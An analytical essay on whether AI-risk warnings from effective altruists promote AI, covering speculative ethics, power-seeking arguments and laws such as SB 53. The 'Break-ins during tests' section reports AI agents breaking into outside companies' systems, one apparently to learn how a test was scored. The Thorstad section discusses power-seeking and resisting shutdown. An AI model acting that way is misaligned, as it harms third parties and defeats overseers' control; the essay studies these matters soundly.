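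Anthropic's founders intended to study safety on the most advanced models and set an example for the industry, and at first they made a commercial sacrifice to do so. According to *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the market leader. Anthropic began selling Claude the following spring, and it is now one of the three companies with the strongest public models.

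If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI and Google would still have been building AI, but with one fewer serious rival, and a race between three companies is probably faster than a race between two. However, Anthropic published a policy in 2023 that ties more capable models to stricter safeguards, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within a year. Nobody has shown which effect was larger. The argument for entering the race because AI is coming regardless is also somewhat circular, since each company that acts on it makes AI's arrival a little more certain and gives the next founder a better reason to enter.

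### The people who want to stop

Gleiberman writes that effective altruists consider halting or banning work on superintelligent AI "wrong-headed". This is mostly fair for the years before 2023. In December 2022, Katja Grace, whose research group AI Impacts is on Gleiberman's list of organisations with funding from the movement, published *Let's Think About Slowing Down AI*. She was puzzled that people who feared AI might destroy the world so rarely considered trying to avoid building it.

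That changed quickly, just as Gleiberman was about to publish. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tallinn helped to found, called on all laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that over 30,000 people signed. One of them was Musk, who had registered a new AI company two weeks earlier. His signature gives Gleiberman's case a strong example of a warning that demands little of the person making it.

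Yudkowsky did not sign the letter, because he thought it asked for too little. In *Time* on 29 March he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, without exceptions for governments or armies. In 2025 he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their institute drafted an international agreement under which governments would monitor AI chips and cap the size of training runs. That September people went on hunger strike in San Francisco and London to call for an end to AI, according to a news report cited in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). In October the Future of Life Institute issued a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included people from well outside effective altruism, such as the AI pioneer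 Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon.

Gleiberman can't exclude Yudkowsky as a rationalist rather than an effective altruist when he disagrees with her thesis, because her own history makes him one of the movement's main sources. She could argue more convincingly that many of these proposals don't rule out building the technology later. The 2025 statement has conditions for lifting the ban, and Soares once wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy. But her conclusion is about where money and policy go, and a ban that might last for decades sends no money to AI laboratories in the meantime.

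The claim about bans is therefore not true of the whole circle today. Some of its members run an AI company and others would like to make that company's work illegal, which a single strategy can't easily explain. Even among those who oppose a ban, only the ones who do so because they want the technology have a transhumanist reason. Others oppose a ban because they think it would fail.

### Whether the charge can be refuted

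The charge can easily be stated so that no evidence could count against it. In that form, executives who praise AI are promoting it, executives who warn about AI are promoting it more cleverly, and Yudkowsky's call for a ban attracts investors by making AI sound powerful. If all of these count as promotion, the charge is no longer a claim about warnings. IFTF's *The Digital Sublime*, a review of Mosco's book, quotes a remark he borrows from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, that myths "are neither true nor false, but living or dead". That may be a good way to study why people tell stories about technology, but Gleiberman also claims that warnings bring money and political attention to AI, and that claim is either true or false.

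A warning can promote a technology whether or not the speaker is sincere. Bristow and colleagues argue that talk of extinction benefits companies by making their products sound powerful, helping them recruit, attracting investors, and giving executives influence over regulation. They add that well-meaning academics can serve companies' interests without intending to. These claims are plausible, but Bristow and colleagues rely mainly on commentators and don't measure the benefits or weigh them against the harm to companies when the same talk frightens customers and voters. Marc Andreessen, one of the best-known investors in AI, would have reason to welcome the warnings if they reliably made AI companies more valuable, but he seems to think they hurt. His *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which Belsunces Gonçalves treats as a model of free-market thinking about technology, lists "existential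 risk" among the ideas he opposes.

The complaint also applies to many people outside effective altruism. *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* quotes an essay by the historian of technology Lee Vinsel about researchers who take the boasts of entrepreneurs, "flip them, and start talking about 'risks'". This would describe anyone who predicts that AI will take most people's jobs, including many critics of effective altruism. Some critics of the industry have grown impatient with this kind of argument. *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us* argues that dismissing AI doom as advertising is "dangerously inadequate" for understanding what is going on when AI is already disrupting work.

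On motives, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, reply that AI safety can't be much of a scheme for collecting money, since the field is small, and that humanity would be better off if safety turned out to be easy and all its researchers lost their jobs. The second point doesn't address motives, because people often want to keep jobs that the world would be better off not needing. A better test of sincerity is what the speaker sacrifices. Both a sincere person and a cynic might give a warning that requires no sacrifice, but giving up sales or a lead over rivals is harder to explain as public relations. By that standard, Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 is evidence of sincerity, while OpenAI's promise of computing power is very weak evidence.

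### Tests from late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, from The Next Web (November 2026), reports that a laboratory would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman also said that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. That drops the claim of inevitability, at least in words, and differs sharply from Altman's email of 2015. But the limits are meant to evolve, so the proposal is still a plan for building in stages, with the companies helping to decide when each stage is safe. Drug regulation also works in stages and isn't seen as a ploy to sell dangerous products, but drug companies don't write their own approval rules.

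They suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick. Lower scores are better, and a score of eight means that the model is, on average, as unsure of what comes next as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error.

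If Kaplan is right, a company could respect the limit and keep making its models more capable by other means. Such a limit would serve inoculation well, because it would reassure the public while hardly slowing any company down. This doesn't show that Altman and Brockman wanted the limit for that reason, and Kaplan works for a competitor that would be subject to the same rule. A limit, on any measure, that stopped one of these companies from training or selling a model it could otherwise afford to build would be good evidence against Gleiberman's reading. If the companies keep agreeing on the principle but no limit ever constrains them, that reading will look much more plausible.

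Another test is the lawsuit that Public Citizen and other non-profits filed in San Francisco on 12 November against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking for a halt to further development of the most advanced models. *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity. Inoculation is supposed to protect people from attack, but here the warnings are being used against the companies whose leaders gave them. This can't prove that the warnings were sincere, since a tactic can backfire. The companies' defence may be better evidence. They could argue that courts are the wrong place to regulate AI and still stand by their warnings. If they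 instead tell the judge that the dangers are too speculative to act on, while telling governments to act on them urgently, it would be hard to keep believing that they meant the warnings.

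## Speculative ethics: acting on harms that have not happened

Nearly twenty years before that lawsuit, philosophers were arguing about when a danger is too speculative to act on. Their debate was about nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Gleiberman's account of how imagined futures turn into present duties comes from that debate.

### From "if" to "then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, objects in *If and Then* (2007) to what he calls speculative ethics, in which people start with a technology that might be possible, treat that remote possibility as a likely development, and conclude that they must act now. He developed this criticism for a 2006 conference in Oxford on life extension and human enhancement.

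Nordmann's clearest example is about ageing. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could ever stop people ageing, society would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder, but not to call anyone who doubts the research will succeed an accomplice to murder. The first claim creates no obligations until the treatment exists, while the second would oblige people to support the research however unlikely it is to work. Nordmann doesn't name anybody who made the second claim, though he quotes de Grey as seeing no difference between preventing a death through medicine and preventing one by defeating ageing.

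Nordmann accepts thought experiments as long as nobody mistakes them for forecasts. He also accepts some warnings about the future. For example, he approves of how people dealt with global warming, because they checked that the trend was real before looking for ways to slow it, and they didn't have to assume any breakthrough in basic science.

Nordmann also objects to where Bostrom and Ord place the burden of proof in their paper on enhancement. Normally, people who want something done have to produce evidence that it needs doing. Nordmann thinks Bostrom and Ord reversed this by expecting people who see no need for enhancement to show that they aren't simply biased towards the status quo. He compares this to creationists who argue that, since biologists can't prove evolution absolutely, schools should teach creationism as one more unproven theory.

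His other complaint is that speculative ethics draws attention away from current problems. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) give the example of ethicists who worried that future machines might invade people's privacy by reading their thoughts. Doctors were already treating Parkinson's disease with electrodes in the brain, which can also change moods and even personalities, but few of those ethicists were studying this. The editors of a book on nanotechnology had argued that raising an irrelevant concern is better than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip reply that this ignores what else the ethicists could have done with their time. They also noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to ask for ethical discussion of it, because the discussion made their promises more credible. This is close to Gleiberman's idea of inoculation.

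It is hard to tell in advance which futures deserve to be ignored, as one of Nordmann's own examples shows. He criticised the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words with their brain signals. The devices had gone from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and the minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress they might match natural speech by 2020. Nordmann was right that nobody had good reason to expect the rate to last. But in 2023 two Californian teams reported brain implants that let paralysed women communicate at 62 and 78 words a minute, a little under half the speed of ordinary conversation. The forecast was too optimistic, but it was a better guide than dismissing the idea would have been. (The implants pick up attempts to move the mouth and tongue, so Nordmann's doubts about reading thoughts still stand.)

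### Bostrom's fifty years

Gleiberman's main example of speculative ethics is Bostrom's statement that there is "no warrant for dismissing the possibility" of machines with greater-than-human intelligence within fifty years. She takes him to mean that since nobody can prove such machines won't arrive, people should start planning "as if" they will.

The passage continues with the claim that this possibility "merits serious attention", which is a much weaker demand. A doctor who thinks a lump merits serious attention orders a test but doesn't yet book surgery.

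Bostrom also gives reasons, which Gleiberman leaves out. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000; printed in the journal *Futures* in 2003) starts with hardware. Estimates of the human brain's processing power ranged from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The fastest supercomputer at the time managed about 10 million, and IBM was building one a hundred times faster. If speeds kept doubling every two years, the best computers would pass the highest estimate before 2019. Supercomputers did reach roughly that speed in 2018.

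Bostrom's argument about software is weaker. He imagines that researchers might copy the brain's methods of learning, or that tiny machines might take a frozen brain apart and record every connection in it. The tiny machines are the kind of assumed breakthrough that Nordmann objects to, and Bostrom himself calls that approach "science-fiction-like".

Nordmann criticizes an almost identical passage from one of Bostrom's later essays, reading it as moving from "we can't be certain" to "both outcomes are equally likely". But Bostrom argues only that assuming AI is impossible, or thousands of years away, is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. He rejects overconfidence in either direction without saying how likely AI is.

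So the sentence Gleiberman quotes does not commit the error, but Bostrom comes closer to it elsewhere. In the same essay he predicts "with great confidence" that machines as clever as people would lead to machines far cleverer than people, although he is less sure how quickly. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, his reply to critics of the essay, he says he defended a "substantial probability" that machines will outsmart humans within fifty years. That is a bolder claim than saying nobody can dismiss the possibility, which might be true of a 1 per cent chance that few people would call substantial. A reader who accepted the modest claim could easily come away believing the bolder one. But when a commentator wanted to start outlining "the lines of struggle" immediately, Bostrom disagreed, because people still understood so little about AI that they should keep an open mind.

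Gleiberman could reply that serious attention is scarce. That is fair, but then the dispute is about whether AI deserved the attention. The fifty years end in about 2050, and AI systems already write working software and prove new theorems. Anyone who dismissed the possibility in 2003 was wrong. This doesn't prove that Bostrom reasoned well, since people sometimes make good predictions for bad reasons, and developers didn't build these systems by copying a human brain.

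Nordmann also separates reasonable extrapolations from speculative ones by asking whether researchers are currently getting money to pursue the imagined future. Superhuman AI now passes this test easily, because several companies openly say they are trying to build it. By Nordmann's standard, people can question that aim today without first settling whether the companies will succeed, which is what Gleiberman wants them to do.

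### The case for speculating

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in 2008. She called speculation a red herring because she thought ethicists should work on whatever is most valuable, whether it is close or remote. She argued that if they avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientists would have to proceed without ethical guidance. She also pointed out that an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can favour preparing for a very unlikely event if it would be bad enough, which is why people insure their houses against fire.

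Roache and Nordmann agree that attention is limited and that ethicists should direct it where it does the most good, but they disagree about how much someone has to know about a danger before comparing it with others.

Other writers have looked for a compromise. Armin Grunwald accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, but calls it exploratory philosophy and denies that it can ever be applied ethics. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School argues that the more someone has to guess about a technology's features, the more they should stick to theory and avoid practical recommendations. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* is more favourable to speculation, because speculating lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unvoiced. Limiting speculation to theory works well for a technology that people can withdraw if it turns out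 badly, but less well for one that might do permanent damage, because practical advice may come too late if it has to wait until the technology's features are certain.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks the size of the possible damage should determine how much evidence people ask for. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) responds to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Price helped to found a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, so he was also defending his own field. He compares the problem to a criminal trial, where the prosecution bears the burden of proof because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In the same way, he places the burden on anyone who wants to set aside a danger to the whole species. Nordmann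 calls this a curious reversal, but Price considers it a normal part of managing risk.

Price uses the space shuttle *Challenger* as a warning. Engineers had foreseen that cold weather could make the seals in its rockets fail, and the evening before the launch in January 1986 they argued for hours for a delay. Managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. For AI that might kill everyone, Price suggests a much stricter standard. As a very crude upper limit on the risk, he uses the airlines' rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights. Even a risk that small would mean 800 deaths on average if eight billion lives were at stake.

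### A calculation and where it breaks down

Suppose a government has $100 million to spend. If malaria nets save about one life for every $5,000, the money would save 20,000 people. The government could instead pay for research on preventing an AI catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people now alive. On average, the research would save as many lives as the nets if it lowered the chance of the catastrophe by one in 400,000 (20,000 divided by eight billion).

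Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1 per cent would need the research to remove only a four-thousandth of the danger, which sounds achievable. If their estimate were one in a million, they should buy the nets, because even research that removed the danger completely would save only 8,000 lives on average. So this reasoning doesn't always favour the most dramatic scenario, although critics sometimes suggest it does.

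The obvious difficulty is estimating the probability. Before the *Challenger* disaster, NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of losing a shuttle of one in 100,000 per flight, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost with their crews, so the engineers were about right. If two advisers' estimates for AI also differed by a factor of 1,000, one might need the research to remove a four-thousandth of the danger and the other a quarter. Price replies that risk managers nearly always rely on rough judgements by experts, and that AI differs from the shuttle only in degree. But that difference matters, because an engineer can chill a rubber seal and see whether it still springs back, while nobody has a comparable test for whether a future AI system would kill everyone.

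The stakes cause another problem when we also count future people. The table shows how small a reduction in risk would then match the 20,000 lives the nets save.

| Lives at stake | Reduction in risk that matches the nets |
|---|---|
| 8 billion people alive today | 1 in 400,000 |
| 125 trillion people, if humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species | 1 in 6 billion |
| 10³⁸ simulated people, Bostrom's figure for a single century in a settled supercluster | 1 in 5 × 10³³ |

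Nobody can tell whether a research grant lowers the chance of extinction by one in six billion or raises it by the same amount, perhaps by giving AI companies a useful technique. When the stakes are as large as those in the bottom row, the answer depends entirely on guesses that nobody could check. Philosophers call an extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to save a trillion lives by magic in return. If you say this is too unlikely, he can always promise to save more.

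Price agrees that this objection is reasonable in general, but says it hardly applies to AI because the claimed chances of disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a good defence for someone who worries about people alive today and puts the risk at a few per cent, but it doesn't help longtermists who argue that the future is so large that even a minute reduction in risk outweighs everything else.

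Under Price's principle, many possible catastrophes besides those from AI also deserve attention, such as hostile aliens, an engineered fungus, or a physics experiment that destroys the planet. A committee that spent one week on each of a thousand such scenarios would need about twenty years. Some scenarios also call for opposite actions, since building AI might kill everybody, but not building it might leave humanity defenceless against something else. The committee would have to sort the scenarios by the evidence for each, which is the "reality check" that Nordmann and Rip wanted.

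The amount of evidence needed to act on a possible harm should depend on the action. Employing ten researchers for a year might cost $2 million, which would otherwise buy enough bed nets to save 400 people from malaria. The research would be worth as much as the nets if it lowered the risk of death for everyone alive today by one in 20 million, so it doesn't take much evidence to justify a first look. Permanently banning a technology does far more harm, if only because the technology might have cured diseases. A few people's guesses are a poor reason for such a ban, or for laws governing systems nobody has built yet.

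### Two recent critics

Dejan Grba, an artist and researcher in Belgrade, wants to keep speculation of this kind out of policy altogether. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) argues that people know too little about the probabilities to calculate with them, and that what they count as valuable depends on their own preferences. Superhuman AI would also be a unique event, so nobody can check a forecast of it against earlier cases, and researchers don't even agree on what intelligence is.

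These are good reasons to distrust precise numbers, but they are equally good reasons to distrust confident reassurance, because nobody can promise that a unique event will go well if it can't be forecast. People can also learn about an unprecedented event by studying its parts, as the *Challenger* engineers did, and they can test whether a system can break into a computer without first defining intelligence.

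Grba is more persuasive about the harm that precautions can do. He cites a 2019 paper in which Bostrom considers how to stop anyone from using some future invention to devastate civilisation. One option is for everybody to wear a device with cameras and microphones, which the state would monitor with the help of AI. The loss of freedom would be certain and immediate, whereas the invention might never exist. A fair assessment of any precaution has to include such harms, which are very large for mass surveillance and quite small for testing an AI system before its release.

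David Thorstad, a philosopher, examines one of the main arguments that AI might destroy humanity. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, the argument goes, so AI systems with almost any goal will seek power, and very capable ones may take it from humanity for good. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

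- *Goal Realization*: some things, such as money or staying switched on, would help an agent to achieve a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

The argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which the other two claims don't establish. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

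One argument for the catastrophic claim is that AI systems often learn goals their makers didn't intend. For example, a system trained to open chests with keys began to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad accepts that such things happen but says no known case comes close to the degree of error the argument needs, and that many involve very simple systems. He asked GPT-4o, a much more capable language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer that had to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a system that describes the right action in conversation may not take it when it has a task to finish.

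The other support is a 2021 mathematical proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain sense, most possible goals favour keeping one's options open. In a simplified version, an AI system can either shut down or stay on and end up in one of four other states. A random ranking of the five states puts shutdown first only one time in five, so a system that aims for the top-ranked state has a reason to stay on four times out of five.

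Thorstad replies with a thought experiment called Dreamland, in which the system can also enter a closed area of a hundred harmless states where it only counts sheep. By the same reasoning, the best state will nearly always be in Dreamland, so most AI systems will go there and stay. That would give engineers an easy way to make AI safe. If that conclusion sounds absurd, then counting states is a poor way to predict what an AI system will do.

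Thorstad thinks that swapping a system's values on paper is a poor way to judge which values it is likely to have, because developers don't choose them at random. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Somebody could swap those two values on paper and get a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean he nearly became that person. His upbringing made it unlikely, and training might do the same for an AI system. How reliably training does this is an empirical question that can't be settled by his argument or the theorem.

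Thorstad concludes that the leading arguments fail to establish the catastrophic claim, not that the claim is false. He thinks governments should want a better argument before giving the danger as much weight as they have, and that doubts about it make work on poverty and health more attractive by comparison. The malaria net calculation supports this. If someone's estimate of the danger falls from 1 per cent to one in 10,000, the research must remove a fortieth of the danger, instead of a four-thousandth, to match the nets. Price could still answer that a flawed argument for a danger is not enough reason to stop investigating it.

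### Break-ins during tests

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI agents coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to learn how OpenAI was scoring a test. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that in four tests its Claude models had entered real outside systems after it told them they were in a simulation.

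When Nordmann was writing, an AI agent breaking into a real company while pursuing another goal was hypothetical. It is now a real problem with victims, so his objection no longer applies to it. People who care only about the harms AI does today have as much reason to study these cases as people who fear extinction from AI.

The OpenAI case also supports Thorstad's middle claim, Goal Pursuit, because the agents sought access to somebody else's computers as a means to an end. It makes GPT-4o's good answers about cancer less reassuring as well. The Anthropic cases are harder to interpret, since an agent that attacks a real company while believing it is imaginary may be mistaken about the facts rather than about right and wrong, though the company suffers the same break-in.

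None of this, including trying to learn one's test score, comes close to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. To take control from humanity permanently, AI agents would have to seek that outcome or be indifferent to it, and keep defeating every attempt to stop them. The break-ins also happened in cybersecurity tests, where attacking computers is often part of the task, and Anthropic ran its models without some of the safeguards in its released products.

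The break-ins also leave the probability that AI will kill everyone unknown. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first searched 141,000 records of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and later widened the search to 481 million records without finding a fifth case. Four cases are about one in 35,000 of the smaller set and one in 120 million of the larger, so people can quote whichever rate suits their aim of alarming or calming others.

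The break-ins can still change a person's estimate of the chance of extinction. Suppose someone put it at 1 per cent and thinks events like these were twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Their estimate should then rise to about 2 per cent. But the factor of two is also a guess. Someone who expected such break-ins whether or not AI agents would ever threaten humanity has no reason to change their estimate. They still have good reason to want the internet connection checked before the next test.

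## Anticipatory governance: how forecasts become rules

A company that checks an internet connection before a test is acting on something that may never happen. When governments act this way towards a whole technology, some scholars call it anticipatory governance. Gleiberman uses the term as a criticism, but the researchers who popularized it mean something different by it and use it as praise.

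### Two meanings of one term

Gleiberman describes anticipatory governance as a kind of pre-emption, in which people act on an imagined future and it hardly matters whether that future would have arrived. She supports this with a remark by the philosopher Brian Massumi, which she found in the geographer Ben Anderson's *Hope for nanotechnology* (2007), a study of the hopes for nanotechnology in two British government reports.

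Three years later, Anderson (2010), in *Preemption, precaution, preparedness*, drew distinctions that her definition leaves out. Precaution means halting a process after somebody has identified a danger but before the damage becomes permanent, even if scientists are still unsure about the danger. Pre-emption starts before any definite danger exists and works by creating something new. His examples include starting a war to forestall an attack and making new viruses to help control infectious disease. Preparedness means limiting the damage after an event, for instance with emergency medical centres, rather than trying to prevent the event.

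These distinctions partly support Gleiberman. Founding an AI company so that somebody careful builds the feared technology first is pre-emption in Anderson's sense, and she complains that it brings that technology closer. But Anderson lists moratoriums on new technologies under precaution. A pause in training large models responds to an imagined future without building anything, and so does an emergency plan. He also warns against "facile denunciation" of everything people do on behalf of the future, and would rather ask whose lives an action protects and whose it damages.

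The other meaning comes from David Guston, a political scientist who ran a centre on nanotechnology and society at Arizona State University. *The Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (Guston, 2010) describes a society's capacity to manage a new technology while that is still possible. His centre tried to build this capacity through foresight, public engagement and "integration", in which social scientists work alongside engineers in the laboratory. Guston rejects prediction and wants people instead to discuss several plausible futures and consider the many options between "doing" and "banning", such as licences, liability rules and testing.

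In one workshop, researchers worked through scenarios about a table-top device they were designing to detect disease before symptoms appear. They then changed the focus of their research. In spring 2008 the centre brought together ordinary citizens in six parts of the United States to discuss nanotechnology and human enhancement, which is the transhumanists' subject.

If Gleiberman used "anticipatory governance" in Guston's sense, she would have to reverse her criticism and say that effective altruists do too little of it. On her account, they consider only the futures they themselves hope for or fear, and most effective altruists are white men from privileged backgrounds who like computer science and analytic philosophy. By Guston's standard, the remedy is to consider more futures and involve more people. This version of the criticism is less dramatic but easier to test, because anyone can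 find out who took part.

A funding shortfall helped determine which futures Guston's own centre examined. The centre planned four research themes and proposed to spend $13 million, but the National Science Foundation gave it $6.2 million. It kept privacy and human enhancement and dropped environmental health and safety, along with equity and political economy, though it later brought equity back in a new form. Guston's article *Understanding 'anticipatory governance'* (2014) answers critics who think that researchers doing such work are too close to the engineers and share their hubris.

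### From a scenario to a legal duty

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which came into force on 1 January 2026, addresses a hypothetical catastrophe in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Under the act, AI might contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. No AI system had done any of these things on that scale when legislators voted.

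Legislators couldn't measure a catastrophe that hadn't happened, so they needed a sign of danger they could measure. They chose the amount of computing used to train a model and set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number of operations is to multiply the number of adjustable values in the model by the number of word fragments it learns from, and then by six. A model with a trillion adjustable values that learns from 17 trillion fragments just exceeds the threshold.

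A developer above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and follow it. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't forbid anyone to train or sell a model.

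The weakest part of this chain is the link between computing power and danger, and it weakens with time. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every year, then in three years a model as capable as one at the threshold today will need only an eighth as much, and its developer will have no obligations to the state. Legislators expected something like this and asked a state department to recommend new definitions every year from the start of 2027.

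The European Union's AI Act, whose rules for such models have applied since August 2025, sets the threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. A company whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it is an exception. If the argument fails, the company must test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The Act's examples of systemic risk range from help with weapons to disinformation and discrimination, so an anticipatory rule can also cover harms that AI already causes.

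By comparison, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), from the AI safety literature, recommends developing AI slowly enough to make existential risk negligible, for example below 0.001 per cent per century, or one chance in ten million per year. This threshold may be a sensible aim, but it would not work as a law because no inspector could tell whether a laboratory had met it.

### If-then commitments

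The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude sign of danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts. The alternative is to wait and measure what the finished model can do. Karnofsky set out this idea in 2024 as "if-then commitments". A company promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, then certain safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they aren't ready. In one of his examples, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, then the company makes sure that ordinary users can't easily get this help from it.

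| | SB 53 | A typical if-then commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | A novice makes a biological weapon with a model's help |
| Measurable sign | Computing used in training | The model's results in tests of relevant skills |
| Threshold | 10²⁶ operations | Real help to someone with only basic training |
| Duty | Publish a safety plan, follow it, report incidents | Add safeguards, or delay the model |
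| Who enforces it | The state's attorney general | The company itself |

The two now overlap, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe thresholds of this kind in their published plans and to follow those plans.

Waiting is attractive because expensive safeguards may never be necessary. Suppose that safeguards cost $100 million a year and that the dangerous ability will arrive in ten years. A company that waits to add them until a test detects the ability saves $1 billion. But if the test misses the ability one time in five, and every miss ends in disaster, waiting is cheaper only if the disaster would cost less than $5 billion. An engineered pandemic would cost far more.

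Real tests are often inconclusive. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards against misuse for weapons. The company had not established that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. Nordmann had accused Bostrom and Ord of reversing the burden of proof in this way. Here the reversal seems reasonable, because the safeguards mainly blocked a narrow range of requests and made the model harder to steal. It would be much less reasonable to shut an industry because nobody could rule out a danger.

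Companies can also withdraw their promises. In April 2025 OpenAI said that it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a pause by one company would achieve little while others carried on. This is the same argument from inevitability, and the change removed the most demanding part of Anthropic's commitment.

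### The world as we know it

If-then commitments avoid the mistake Nordmann first complained about, because they keep the "if" until somebody has measured something. But he also objects to Guston's kind of anticipatory governance. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he distinguishes preparing for surprises in the world as we know it from trying to anticipate a different world. Firefighters can train for a plane crashing into a nuclear power plant, and learner drivers can watch for a child running after a ball, because similar things have happened before.

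Nobody can prepare in the same way for a world that a new technology has transformed. The people in that world will have changed with it and will judge the technology by values we can't foresee, so Nordmann considers it paternalistic to judge the technology for them. Fracking is another of his examples of what people miss when they look too far ahead. It was an old idea, but it surprised policymakers because they expected the latest science to determine where energy would come from.

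Most of SB 53 concerns kinds of harm that have already happened. A Japanese cult killed more than a dozen people with home-made nerve gas on the Tokyo underground in 1995, and criminals carry out cyberattacks every day. Legislators can worry that AI will help with such crimes without knowing what society will be like in 2060. Escape from human control was harder to connect to past events when they wrote the law, but AI agents have since broken into outside companies during tests, which is at least a small version of such an escape.

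Nordmann's objection would be much stronger against a law that permanently banned digital minds, or one that told officials to protect humanity's chance of settling the galaxy. Such laws would rest on guesses about what people will value in a world no one has seen. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act contains any such provision. Both laws make sense without transhumanist values, regardless of who paid the people who lobbied for them, and this counts against Gleiberman's account of how imagined futures shape policy.

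Guston replied to Nordmann that an "ethical ostrich" who looks only at the present may help to perpetuate its injustices. Nordmann answers that people can still imagine other worlds, as long as they treat them as proposals rather than forecasts. Under an if-then commitment, superhuman AI is not a proposal that people could reject, because the commitment covers how a company should build more capable models but not whether anyone should.

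### Who chooses the scenarios

Different imagined futures lead to different rules. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares the visions of Yudkowsky's institute, of techno-optimists such as Andreessen, and of Gebru's institute, DAIR. Yudkowsky's institute sees a threat to human survival and wants a coordinated international response. The techno-optimists fear stagnation, so they treat regulation as part of the danger. DAIR imagines a future in which power has been redistributed, and it neither fears extinction nor celebrates growth. Critics of effective altruism such as Gebru therefore also have an imagined future that favours certain policies.

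Cremer and Kemp think research on existential risk has relied too heavily on one such vision. *Democratising Risk* calls it the techno-utopian approach and traces it to three beliefs: transhumanism, the total utilitarian view that more happy lives make a better world, and a strong form of longtermism. Most people don't hold these beliefs, although researchers in the field often speak for humanity. The approach also suits elites who are adding to the risk. Cremer and Kemp worry that it is easy to misuse, because people who believe everything is at stake may accept emergency measures they would otherwise reject.

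*Democratising Risk* suggests that researchers separate the study of how catastrophes happen from the ethics of what would be lost. Someone estimating the chance that a pandemic kills everybody would then not have to decide whether a world without space travel counts as a failure. The paper also recommends learning from the latest work on risk assessment, bringing more kinds of people into the field, and making the field's policy recommendations more democratic.

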